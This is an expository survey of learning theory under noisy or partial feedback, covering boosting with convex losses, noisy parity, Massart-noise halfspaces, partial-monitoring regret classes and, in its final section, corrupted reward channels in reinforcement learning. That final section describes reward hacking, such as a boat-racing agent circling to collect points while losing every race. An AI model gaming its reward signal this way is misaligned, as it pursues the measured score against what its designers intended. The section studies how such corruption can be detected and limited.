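Boosting algorithms combine simple rules, called base classifiers, into one weighted vote. Each base classifier hᵢ assigns each input x a number between −1 and 1. The booster chooses weights αᵢ, computes the total F(x) = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ(x), and predicts "yes" if F(x) is positive. With labels y coded as +1 and −1, the product y·F(x) is large when the vote is correct by a wide margin and negative when it is wrong. Many boosters choose the weights that minimise the average of φ(y·F(x)) for some potential function φ. The best-known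 booster, AdaBoost, uses φ(z) = e^(−z).

Practitioners had long noticed that AdaBoost does badly on noisy data, and the usual explanation was that its exponential potential puts too much weight on mislabelled examples. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed that potentials of the same type that give these examples less weight can't solve the problem. Their result covers any potential φ(z) that is convex and never increases, has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and tends to zero as z grows. The potentials of AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost all meet these conditions.

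The dataset has four examples in the plane, all with the true label "yes", and the two base classifiers are the coordinates x₁ and x₂. For a small number γ, the examples are:

- one at (1, 0), which Long and Servedio call the large-margin example,
- one at (γ, 5γ), the "puller",
- two at (γ, −γ), the "penalizers".

The rule "yes if x₁ is positive" classifies all four examples correctly, and without noise a booster soon finds a vote that does too. Long and Servedio prove that for every such φ and every flip rate σ strictly between 0 and one half, there is a γ for which the booster's vote misclassifies both penalizers, which leaves it with 50% accuracy. The booster already has access to the exact noisy distribution, so more labels can't help.

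A calculation with γ = 0.02 and σ = 0.1 shows how this happens for the logistic potential φ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)), which LogitBoost uses up to scaling.

| | Best linear vote | Best unrestricted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score at (1, 0) | 2.45 | 2.20 |
| Score at the puller | 0.98 | 2.20 |
| Score at each penalizer | −0.14 | 2.20 |
| Average potential | 0.561 | 0.325 |
| True labels it gets right | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

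To give the three examples near the origin a confident score using x₁ alone, the booster would need a weight of about 100. One label in ten at (1, 0) is flipped, and each flipped label would then have a potential of about 100. So the booster keeps the weight on x₁ near 2.45 and puts 9.27 on x₂. Each unit of weight on x₂ raises the puller's score by 5γ and lowers each penalizer's by γ, which reduces the average potential but leaves the penalizers misclassified. No linear vote that classifies all four examples correctly has an average potential below 0.574.

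In the theorem, γ depends on the flip rate. With 10% flips, the logistic booster fails only if γ is below about 0.057, and with 1% flips only if it is below about 0.0085. So the theorem doesn't imply that one mislabelled example in a hundred will make a booster fail on ordinary data. Long and Servedio note that boosters may still tolerate noise at rates that depend on γ, and that some "smooth" boosters tolerate even malicious noise at such rates.

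Long and Servedio prove similar failures for boosters that use either of two standard safeguards against overfitting: stopping after any fixed number of rounds, or limiting the total size of the weights to a bound fixed in advance. They leave open whether choosing the bound after seeing the data would work, but doubt it.

They also tested base classifiers that output only yes or no, which the theorem doesn't cover. Each of their 100 datasets had 4,000 examples with 21 yes-or-no features, arranged so that a simple majority vote of the features gives every true label. After they flipped 10% of the labels, AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost had average training errors of 33%, 30% and 27%.

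### Whether the model is to blame

Many later papers shortened this result to the claim that noise defeats convex boosters. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue that the failure comes from the class of linear separators, not from the loss or the algorithm. Their preprint, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022), first extends the negative result to losses that treat the two classes differently, with which accuracy can even fall below 50%.

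They then present a booster, ModaBoost, that follows the same recipe of convex losses and reweighted examples but can build several types of model. When it builds a linear vote on the four examples, it fails within two rounds if it uses the square loss. It succeeds when it builds any of these:

- decision trees, which sort examples into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests and give each group its own score,
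- alternating decision trees, which add up the scores from several such series,
- nearest-neighbour votes,
- branching programs, which are like trees except that separate branches can merge again.

Trees succeed because they can score one group without changing the score of another. Symmetric flips don't change which label is more common in a group, so a tree labels the group correctly as long as the loss treats both classes alike and the sample is large enough. A linear vote has only two weights for three distinct points, and it can't give all of them the score of 2.20 in the right-hand column of the table.

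The four examples are easy for a tree, however. Every true label is "yes", so a tree with no tests is already right, and Mansour and colleagues report that ModaBoost needs just one round. A linear vote would also succeed if it had a constant as a third base classifier. But the same conclusion is supported by a slightly harder dataset that adds the mirror image of each example, with the true label "no". By symmetry, the best weight for the constant is now zero and the linear vote still gets half the examples wrong, while a tree with one test, on the sign of x₁, gets all eight right.

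The positive results also have limits. Mansour and colleagues assume that the booster trains on the whole domain, so they don't study how well its models predict new examples. Their general guarantee for trees also allows the number of rounds to grow exponentially in the number needed for a linear vote, while for branching programs the growth is only polynomial.

Long and Servedio had already pointed out much of this. They explain that their proof relies on linear votes, which force a tradeoff between many low-loss errors and a few high-loss ones, and that a booster that could assign any score could make all errors equally low-loss. They also cite boosters based on branching programs that tolerate random label flips at any rate below one half. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about which component is responsible for the failure.

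The failure needs both the convex potential and the linear class, so neither short version of the result is quite right. Given enough labels, a learner that keeps the linear class but picks the vote that disagrees with the fewest labels will classify all four examples correctly. In their preprint, Mansour and colleagues themselves warn against blaming the model alone, and suggest that keeping linear rules for their simplicity may require giving up convexity.

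### The unhinged loss

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson proposed another repair in 2015, which keeps both convexity and linear rules. They dropped the requirement that φ tend to zero and used the "unhinged" loss φ(z) = 1 − z, which can become negative. Averaged over flips at rate σ, this loss is

(1 − σ)(1 − z) + σ(1 + z) = 1 − (1 − 2σ)z.

The flips only change the slope, so the same weights minimise the loss on noisy labels and on clean ones. The learner has to limit the length of the weight vector, because otherwise it could keep lowering the loss by scaling the weights up. The three authors also proved that, among convex losses of this type, only the unhinged loss has a stronger version of this robustness.

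It works on the four examples. The best weights point in the direction of the average of y·x, here (1 + 3γ, 3γ), which gives every example a positive score.

Long and Servedio (2021) responded with a new dataset in *The perils of being unhinged*. Half of its examples are at (γ, −2γ), a quarter at (1, 0) and a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)), all with the label "yes". For γ = 0.05, the average of y·x is about (0.288, 0.200), which gives the examples at (γ, −2γ) a score of about −0.006. The negative score means the learner is wrong on half the data even without noise, although the rule "yes if x₁ is positive" again classifies every example correctly.

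This doesn't contradict the robustness theorem, which guarantees only that noise makes the learner no worse than it would be on clean labels. A loss can have this property and still lead to poor predictions with or without noise. Long and Servedio mention that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so their example is again a worst case. But the example does show that a proof of noise robustness has to come with a proof that the method works on clean labels.

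### How a restricted class turns noise into a floor

In the boosting example, the linear class contains a rule with no errors but still isn't rich enough for the logistic loss on noisy labels. Statisticians use the term "misspecification" for this kind of mismatch between a model class and the data. Under misspecification, label noise can create an error floor even when the learner minimises zero-one loss directly and the annotators are right more often than wrong in every group.

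Suppose that patients have a disease exactly when their value on a blood test is medium. Half of the patients have low values, 30% have medium values, and 20% have high values. The recorded diagnoses are always right for low and high values, but 40% of those for medium values are wrong. The learner chooses only among rules of the form "ill above some threshold".

| Rule | Wrong about the truth | Disagrees with the records |
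|---|---|---|
| Medium and high values are ill | 20% | 32% |
| Nobody is ill | 30% | 18% |
| Only high values are ill | 50% | 38% |
| Everybody is ill | 70% | 82% |
| Majority vote in each group (not a threshold rule) | 0% | 12% |

With clean labels, the learner would pick the rule in the top row. With the noisy records, it picks "nobody is ill" at any sample size, and its risk is 10 percentage points higher than that of the best rule in its class. A mistake about a group adds to the disagreements only in proportion to 1 − 2σ(x), where σ(x) is the group's flip rate, so mistakes about the medium group count for a fifth of what they would with clean labels. If annotators spread the same number of errors evenly, at a rate of 12%, all mistakes would count equally and the learner would again pick the best threshold.

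A richer class avoids this floor. About 65 records per group are enough for the majority vote to be right about the medium group with 95% probability. Even a learner that must output a threshold can avoid the extra 10 points by taking the majority vote in each group and then choosing the threshold that best fits these votes. A learner that knows the flip rates can instead divide each group's contribution by 1 − 2σ(x). So the 10 points come from fitting the restricted class directly to the noisy records, and the other 20 points are approximation error.

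A model class rich enough to make a separate prediction for each of a million small groups needs enough records in every group, and one rich enough to fit every record will reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

### Noisy parity

In the parity problem, each example x is a random string of d bits. Its true label is 1 if x has an odd number of ones at a fixed, secret set of positions, and 0 otherwise. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) describes the noisy version as a system of linear equations in which each equation holds with some probability between one half and one.

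If the labels are clean, a learner can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations together until only one unknown is left. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) states that this takes on the order of m·d² steps for m equations in d unknowns. For 1,000 equations and 1,000 unknowns, that is about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

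This method fails on noisy labels because errors accumulate when labels are added. If each label is wrong with probability σ, the sum of k labels is wrong with probability ½(1 − (1 − 2σ)^k). At σ = 0.1, a sum of ten labels is wrong 45% of the time, and solving for one unknown typically requires adding hundreds of labels. The learner could instead pick 1,000 examples and succeed if all their labels are right, but the chance of this is about 2 in 10⁴⁶.

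The labels still contain enough information to identify the secret subset. It agrees with about 90% of them, while a wrong subset agrees with about half. With 10,000 examples, the chance that any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ wrong subsets agrees with even 70% of the labels is less than e^(−100). A learner with unlimited time could therefore try every subset and keep the best. There is no error floor and the sample size is modest, so the only obstacle is that the search takes too long.

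Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) makes the usual assumption that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds the secret with constant probability once d is large, and derives a new hardness result from it. Extra examples don't seem to help much. If the secret subset has only k positions, trying all subsets of that size takes time of order d^k. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the best known algorithm takes time d^(ck) for a constant c below 1, even with unlimited examples.

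Using a larger model does not avoid this limit. If a fast learner produced a predictor of any form, such as a neural network, that was right on clearly more than three quarters of all strings, anyone could use it to find the secret. For each position i, they could take many random strings, change position i in each, and check whether the prediction changes. For most strings, it changes exactly when position i is in the secret subset, so a majority vote shows whether i belongs to the subset. A fast and accurate learner would therefore disprove the assumption, whatever its model class.

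The difficulty also extends to learning junta distributions, in which only a few of many variables matter. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives reductions in both directions between this problem and noisy parity, so progress on one would carry over to the other.

### Halfspaces under Massart noise

A halfspace labels examples "yes" on one side of a flat boundary and "no" on the other. It can be learned quickly from clean labels, or when annotators flip every label at the same rate. Under Massart noise, the flip rate can vary between examples but never exceeds a cap η below one half. Learning quickly is harder under Massart noise than when every label is flipped at rate η, because the amount of noise can depend on the example x in unknown ways. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a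 Margin* that Massart noise nevertheless looks easier, because it can only mean fewer errors.

Papers on this problem usually measure a rule by how often it disagrees with the recorded labels. OPT is the disagreement rate of the true halfspace, which equals the average flip rate. If annotators flip 20% of the labels on 2% of examples and make no other errors, η is 20% but OPT is only 0.4%. A learner with unlimited time can get arbitrarily close to OPT, but known fast algorithms guarantee only η plus a small ε, which here is just over 20%. A rule that disagrees with 20% of the recorded labels disagrees with the true labels on at least 19.6% of examples.

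The algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the Perspectron, shows where η comes from. It keeps a weight vector w and, for each example x with recorded label y = ±1, adds to w a small multiple of

(y − (1 − 2η)·sign(w·x))·x / (|w·x| + γ).

Here γ is the margin, the smallest distance of any example from the true boundary. For η = 0.2, the factor in front of x has size 0.4 if the current rule agrees with the label and 1.6 if it disagrees. As long as the rule disagrees with more than 20% of labels, the updates move it towards the true halfspace on average. At 20%, agreements and disagreements balance along the direction of w, because 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 1.6. This balance holds whether the disagreements come from the annotators' mistakes or the rule's own, and the guarantee does not hold below 20%.

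*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) independently reached the same error with about the same number of examples. The table shows the progress, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Disagreement rate it guarantees | Examples needed | For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | OPT + ε | 1/(γ²ε) | 10⁴ |
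| Fast, best before these papers | η + ε | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10¹⁰ |
| Fast, 2025 | η + ε | 1/(γ²ε²) | 10⁶ |

The remaining gap of 1/ε between the fast and the unlimited learner may be unavoidable. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite evidence from 2023 that fast learners need on the order of 1/ε² examples even when all labels have the same flip rate. Limited computing time can thus increase the number of examples needed beyond what the noise alone requires.

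The evidence that fast learners can't get error below η comes mainly from the statistical query model, in which a learner can ask for approximate averages over the data but never sees individual examples. Most practical algorithms, including the Perspectron, fit this description. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) showed that no efficient algorithm of this type can guarantee error below some constant fraction of η, even if OPT is nearly zero. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raised the bound to exactly η, which holds even if the overwhelming majority of examples have no noise.

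These results leave out methods that work on single examples, such as Gaussian elimination. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) covers every polynomial-time algorithm, but depends on an assumption about Learning with Errors, a relative of noisy parity in which the equations hold only up to small numerical errors. If no algorithm can solve that problem much faster than in exponential time, no polynomial-time learner can achieve error below a constant fraction of η when η is a small constant. This limit is approximate, whereas the earlier results give the exact value for a restricted type of algorithm.

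Both allow the learner to return any predictor, so a model class larger than the halfspaces doesn't help. Consistent with this, the first fast method to reach error η + ε, from 2019, divided the space into regions with a separate linear rule in each, and a 2020 method matched its error with a single halfspace.

### What changes when the data are Gaussian

The hardness results rely on specially constructed distributions of x. If x instead follows a standard Gaussian distribution, a polynomial-time algorithm gets within ε of OPT for any fixed cap η below one half, provided the boundary passes through the centre of the distribution. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) shows that if flip rates may go all the way up to one half, statistical query algorithms need resources of order at least d^(log(1/ε)), up to a constant in the exponent.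 The same lower bound applies at smaller caps if the boundary may lie away from the centre. This bound grows faster than any polynomial in d and 1/ε but much more slowly than an exponential.

A learner that relies on this assumption has no guarantee if the data aren't Gaussian, and it gives no warning. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, add a test to the learner. Their algorithm either returns a halfspace with a certificate that its disagreement rate is within ε of the best, or rejects the data. If the assumptions hold, it is unlikely to reject. It works as follows:

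1. Find a candidate halfspace with an existing learner.
2. Cut the space into thin slices parallel to the candidate's boundary, and check that each slice contains the share of examples that a Gaussian would put there.
3. Check that certain averages within each slice, such as means and variances, match those of a Gaussian.
4. Check that the recorded labels agree with the candidate often enough within each slice, including when low-degree polynomials put more weight on some examples than on others. A failure here would indicate a region where another halfspace might do better.

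The complexity is d to the power of a polynomial in log(1/ε), close to that of learning without the test. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that testing adds to the complexity when η is close to one half.

The shape of the noise can matter as much as its amount. Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, study halfspaces that put only a small share of examples on the "no" side. The true "no" examples all lie far out in one direction, so their average points towards the boundary. If that share is 1% and annotators flip each label with probability 0.1, only about 8% of the recorded "no" labels are correct. The rest come mostly from the middle of the distribution and dilute the average until it is of little use.

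If annotators instead err mostly near the boundary, the examples they wrongly label "no" lie in nearly the same direction as the true "no" examples and help the learner. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that averaging the examples with the rarer label then finds the direction with about d/p examples, the same order as without noise. This holds even if labels right at the boundary are wrong half the time, as long as the flip rate keeps falling with distance from the boundary.

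They use this to get around a limit on computing time. With the same flip rate everywhere and p close to ε, the best known fast learner needs about d/ε² examples, although d/ε examples contain enough information. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, that is 10¹⁰ examples against 10⁷, ignoring constants and logarithms. Mazumdar and colleagues' learner first takes about d/p labels from annotators who err near the boundary to find the approximate direction. It then needs only about d/ε + 1/ε² evenly flipped labels, or 1.1 × 10⁷ in this example, to find the threshold and refine the direction. The statistical query bound covers only learners whose labels are all evenly flipped, so it doesn't apply to this learner.

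## Feedback that depends on the learner's actions

In the settings above, the learner gets the same feedback whatever it predicts. In many other settings, the learner's choices affect both its losses and the feedback it gets. For example, a bank that turns down a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The learner may therefore have to accept some losses to get information.

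### Two tables

The standard model is called partial monitoring. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, describe a finite game by two tables, each with one row per action and one column per outcome. The loss table gives the loss L(i, j) of action i when the outcome is j, and the signal table gives the signal H(i, j) that the learner then sees. The learner knows both tables in advance. The game lasts T rounds (in this section, T is not the supervision channel), and each round runs as follows:

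1. An opponent picks an outcome j. The opponent may be chance or an adversary, but can't react to the learner's actions.
2. The learner picks an action i without seeing j.
3. The learner sees the signal H(i, j). It also suffers the loss L(i, j), but doesn't see it.

The outcome is the target and the signal is the feedback, so each action has its own supervision channel.

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight:

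R_T = Σₜ L(iₜ, jₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ L(i, jₜ).

The minimax regret of a game is the lowest worst-case expected regret that any learner can achieve. Regret divided by T is the average excess risk relative to the best constant action. So if the minimax regret is proportional to T, the game has an error floor.

### An inspection game

Suppose a buyer has to accept or reject each item in a stream. Each item is good or bad, and a mistake costs 1. In some versions of the game, the buyer can pay c to inspect an item instead of accepting or rejecting it. The last three columns show what the buyer learns from each action.

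| Action | Loss, good item | Loss, bad item | Revealing acceptance | Paid inspection | No signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 1 | Quality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reject | 1 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Inspect | c | c | Not available | Quality | Not available |

Revealing acceptance is a relabelled version of the apple-tasting game in Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*. In that game, a seller can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, and can't sell an apple after tasting it. Paid inspection comes from Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, where a spam filter can output "don't know".

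The regret is the number of items accepted if every item is bad, and the number rejected if every item is good. As in the earlier two-target argument, a buyer who receives no signals behaves the same way in both cases, so the two expected regrets add up to T and at least one of them is T/2 or more.

**Revealing acceptance.** Suppose a share ½ + δ of items is bad, so that rejecting is best. Each acceptance then adds 2δ to the regret on average, and the buyer needs about 1/δ² acceptances to see that most items are bad. Finding this out adds about 1/δ in total, while never finding it out adds at most 2δT. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when δ is about 1/√T, and is then of order √T. If accepting is best, accepting items to learn about them adds no regret. The regret stays low because when δ is small, the buyer needs many acceptances but each adds little regret.

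**Paid inspection with c = 1.** An inspection now costs at least half a unit more than the better guess, however close the share of bad items is to one half, so m inspections add regret of order m. After m inspections, the buyer can still choose the worse guess if the share is within about 1/√m of one half, which adds regret of about T/√m over the whole game. These two amounts balance when m is about T^(2/3), and the total regret is then also of order T^(2/3).

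Suppose that over a million rounds either 50.5% or 49.5% of items are bad, so always guessing the wrong way gives a regret of 10,000. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound on the regret for each number of inspections. The bound is lowest at about 2,500 inspections, which add 1,250 to the regret and still leave an expected loss of 2,500 from wrong guesses. Every buyer therefore has an expected regret of at least about 3,750 on one of the two problems. If the items' qualities are independent, a buyer can come close to this by inspecting the first 3,100 items and then following the majority, which gives a regret of at most about 4,600 whatever the share of bad items.

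The table compares the growth terms, without constants.

| Version | Growth of regret | At one million rounds | Average per round | Rounds needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection is free | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Accepting reveals quality, or inspection costs at most ½ | √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 times as many |
| Inspection costs more than ½ | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 | 8 times as many |
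| Nothing reveals quality | T | 1,000,000 | 1 | No number is enough |

Only the last row has a floor. To bring the average regret down to ε, the buyer needs about 1/ε² rounds when regret grows as √T and about 1/ε³ when it grows as T^(2/3). The second case therefore takes about 1/ε times as many rounds, a penalty that grows as the buyer demands more accuracy.

The threshold for c is ½ because a buyer who guesses at random is wrong half the time. If c is below ½, inspecting is the best action whenever the share of bad items lies between c and 1 − c, so the buyer gets information without adding regret when it is hard to tell whether accepting or rejecting is better. The regret over a fixed number of rounds doesn't jump at c = ½, even though the exponent does. Suppose c = 0.51, the qualities are independent, and between 48% and 52% of items are bad. A buyer who inspects the first 42,000 of a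 million items and then follows the majority has an expected regret of at most about 1,300. If the share is further from ½, the buyer can stop inspecting sooner because the majority becomes clear after fewer items.

### Observability

A game is globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two actions from the signals that some set of actions produces, even if those actions have high losses. Two actions are neighbours if the set of outcome distributions where one is best shares a full boundary with the set where the other is best, like two countries that share a border rather than a single point. A game is locally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours using only signals from actions that are also best whenever those two tie for best.

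In symbols, actions a and b are globally observable if there is a function v of actions and signals such that

Σₖ v(k, H(k, j)) = L(a, j) − L(b, j) for every outcome j.

Local observability also requires v(k, ·) = 0 for every action k outside N_ab, the set of actions that are best wherever a and b are both best.

In the inspection game, the loss of accepting minus the loss of rejecting is 1 for a bad item and −1 for a good one. With revealing acceptance, we can set v(accept, "bad") = 1 and v(accept, "good") = −1, and set v to zero for rejecting. With paid inspection, we must assign the same two values to the inspect action instead. If c is above ½, inspecting is never best, so the game is only globally observable. With no signals, the left-hand side is the same for good and bad items, so no v works.

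A learner that picks action k with probability Pₖ can use v(k, signal)/Pₖ as an unbiased estimate of the loss difference. This resembles the corrected losses of van Rooyen and Williamson, but the requirement is weaker because the learner needs only differences between losses. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a game with two actions, four outcomes and two signals in which the learner can never work out its own loss. It can always tell from the signal which action was better and by how much, however, so the game is locally observable.

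Bartók and colleagues also allow random signals. If accepting an item reveals its quality through a flip channel with σ = 0.2, the earlier correction for label flips changes the values of v from ±1 to ±5/3. The noise raises the constant, but the regret still grows as √T.

### The classification theorem

For every finite game, the minimax regret falls into one of four classes:

- It is zero if one action is best whatever the distribution of outcomes.
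- It grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the game is locally observable and has neighbouring actions.
- It grows as T^(2/3) if the game is globally but not locally observable.
- It grows as T if the game isn't globally observable.

No finite game has a minimax regret that grows as T^0.6, for example. The lower bounds generalise the calculations for the buyer. If global observability fails, two outcome distributions with different best actions produce the same signals under every action. If only local observability fails, two such distributions produce the same signals unless the learner takes actions whose expected loss exceeds that of the best action by a fixed amount. Bartók and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the learner's observations is then at most of order ε² times the number of times the learner takes those actions, where ε is the distance between the distributions.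 Setting ε to about T^(−1/3) gives a lower bound of order T^(2/3).

The proof took several papers. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that a finite game has either linear regret or regret of at most order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues lowered the exponent to 2/3 and showed that no learner can achieve a lower one when requesting a label incurs as much loss as making a mistake. Antos and colleagues then classified almost all games with two outcomes, and Bartók and colleagues extended the result to any finite number of outcomes.

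In the adversarial setting, their theorem did not cover "degenerate" games, in which some action can tie for best but is never the only best action. Paid inspection at exactly c = ½ is one such game. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification by showing how a learner can use such actions to gain information. They also found errors in the earlier proofs, including a step that wrongly exchanged an expectation and a maximum.

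These are worst-case rates, and regret can grow more slowly against an easier opponent. Suppose the buyer with c = 1 knows that the qualities are independent and that the share of bad items is either at most 40% or at least 60%. About 700 inspections then reduce the chance of picking the wrong action to below one in a million, and the regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

Bartók and colleagues give a less obvious example. A seller posts a price and learns only whether the customer buys. To compare prices of 1 and 3, the seller has to know how many customers would pay 2, and posting 1 or 3 doesn't reveal this. So the seller may have to try 2 even when it is a bad price, and the minimax regret is of order T^(2/3). But if the customers' maximum prices cluster steeply enough around one value, only adjacent prices can tie for best. The regret then grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors,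 even if the seller doesn't know about the clustering in advance.

In all these games the learner sees no description x before it acts. Bartók and colleagues cite later work in which the learner does see x first, and local observability is still the key condition for a √T rate there.

### Infinitely many outcomes

The theorem depends on the game being finite. Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, shows that with infinitely many outcomes any exponent from ½ to 1 can occur, even if the learner has only finitely many actions.

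The four classes also apply when losses and signals are linear. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) studies a model in which each action a has a vector ψ_a and an observation matrix M_a. In each round, the opponent picks a hidden vector ℓ. A learner who plays a has a loss equal to the inner product of ψ_a and ℓ, and receives the signal M_aᵀℓ. The game is globally observable if every difference ψ_a − ψ_b is a linear combination of columns of the observation matrices. It is locally observable if, for every convex set of hidden vectors and any two actions a and b that are each best somewhere in the set, ψ_a − ψ_b is a linear combination of columns from only the matrices of actions that are best somewhere in the set.

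Di Gennaro and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows as √T in locally observable games and as T^(2/3) in the other globally observable ones. They prove matching lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, if at least two different actions can be uniquely best and the set of possible hidden vectors contains a ball around zero. Kirschner and colleagues had already found the same classes for games with a fixed hidden vector and noisy signals. The new result covers an adversary who changes the vector every round, and the constants in its bounds depend on how well an action's signals align with the losses.

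One of their examples is a learner whose signal mixes its own loss with the average loss of all actions. If its own loss makes up 10% of the signal, the signals of two actions differ by a tenth of the difference in their losses. The learner can multiply by ten to recover the true difference, so the game is still locally observable. Another locally observable game is one in which the learner picks two options, suffers both losses and sees only the difference between them. This game is a simple relative of learning from human comparisons.

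### What a linear lower bound means

In the inspection game without signals, the best action in hindsight depends on information that the buyer can't get. Rustichini proposed a fairer comparison in 1999, which Lattimore describes as follows:

1. Take the distribution of signals that each action produces. The learner can estimate it by trying every action.
2. Consider all the outcome distributions that would produce the same signals.
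3. The benchmark is the lowest expected loss that a learner can guarantee across all of them, if it may choose its actions at random.

The learner's own random choice is also scored by its expected loss under the worst of these distributions. In symbols, if x is the true outcome distribution and π is a random choice of action, the benchmark is

V*(x) = min_π max_y L(π, y),

where y ranges over the distributions that produce the same signals as x. If each x produces different signals, this is the ordinary regret.

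With no signals, every y is possible, and the buyer gets the best guarantee, V* = ½, by tossing a coin. This buyer can have a standard regret of T/2 but has no Rustichini regret. If accepting a bad item caused a loss of 4 instead of 1, the buyer would do best to accept one item in five at random, and the benchmark would be 0.8.

No finite game is hopeless by this measure. Lattimore cites a general upper bound of order T^(2/3), which some games attain. He also constructs finite games with a rate of T^(4/7), up to smaller factors, so the four classes no longer cover all finite games.

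A linear lower bound on standard regret therefore shows that the signals don't determine the best action, not that the learner uses them poorly. In the game without signals, a better algorithm wouldn't help. Even under a different benchmark, the buyer still gets half the items wrong in the worst case, and only a new kind of signal can change that.

### Corrupted rewards

Partial monitoring assumes that the learner knows the signal table. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the case where it doesn't. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The reward it observes may differ from the one its designers intended. In an example from Amodei and Clark, an agent playing a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly,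 but it lost every race.

The formal model has finitely many states and actions, with probabilities for moving between states. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the observed reward

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

For example, if water in the shower short-circuits a cleaning robot's reward sensor, the observed reward C_s(r) in that state may be 1 whatever the true reward r is. The agent knows only that the real environment belongs to a given class. Its regret over a given number of steps is the expected true reward of the best policy for the real environment minus the expected true reward of the agent's own policy.

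The no-free-lunch theorem for this model assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then, for every policy, starting state and number of steps, the worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof is another two-target argument:

1. Take any environment and build its mirror image. The true reward in each state becomes 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function becomes C_s(1 − r).
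2. The observed rewards are the same in both environments, so the agent behaves in the same way.
3. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step. The best total in one environment is therefore the number of steps minus the worst total in the other.
4. It follows that the agent's two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst totals in the original environment. At least one of them is half of this difference or more.
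5. Choose the original environment so that this difference is as large as possible.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, but cannot tell whether both observations are correct or both are reversed. However it divides its time between the two rooms, it gets at most half the possible reward in at least one of these cases.

The assumption that any corruption is possible is very strong, and Everitt and colleagues say the result isn't surprising, since this assumption leaves no connection between observed and true rewards. But the proof needs only one environment with a large difference between best and worst, along with its mirror image, so a class of two environments can be enough. To escape the theorem, designers have to rule out such pairs. They could assume that observed rewards are always close to the true ones, but the boat and the shower both violate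 this.

Everitt and colleagues instead assume that at most q states are corrupt and that designers may know some states to be safe. These assumptions don't guarantee low regret for two natural kinds of agent: those that maximise observed reward and those that use Bayesian reasoning to maximise expected true reward. Suppose there are ten risky states, two of which may be corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles in the state it prefers. Its observations are consistent with that state having a true reward of 0.1 while another has a true reward of 1, so the average regret per step can be 0.9, even if the agent can move freely and stay in any state.

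This bound doesn't cover an agent that picks one of the ten states at random and stays there. The construction also guarantees that high rewards are common, so the ten true rewards average at least 0.55 and this agent's expected regret is at most about 0.45 per step. Everitt and colleagues develop this idea into agents that choose at random among states with high observed rewards.

Better feedback can remove the floor. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so the only evidence about a corrupt state's reward comes from the corrupt state itself. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states, as when a supervisor in the lab evaluates what the robot did in the shower. They assume that any reward observed from an uncorrupted state is correct, although the agent may not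 be able to observe every state's reward from there.

Consider two states, at most one of them corrupt. If both report that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1, the reports must be true, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent would see the 0 only in the first state and the 1 only in the second, so the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1).

In general, the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can reach every state and can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the majority of reports must be right, because at most q can be false. The agent's average regret then goes to zero. The proof gives only a weak bound on the expected learning time, because it uses an agent that wanders at random. With ten states, four actions and an expected journey of at most five steps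 between any two states, the bound is about 20 billion steps.

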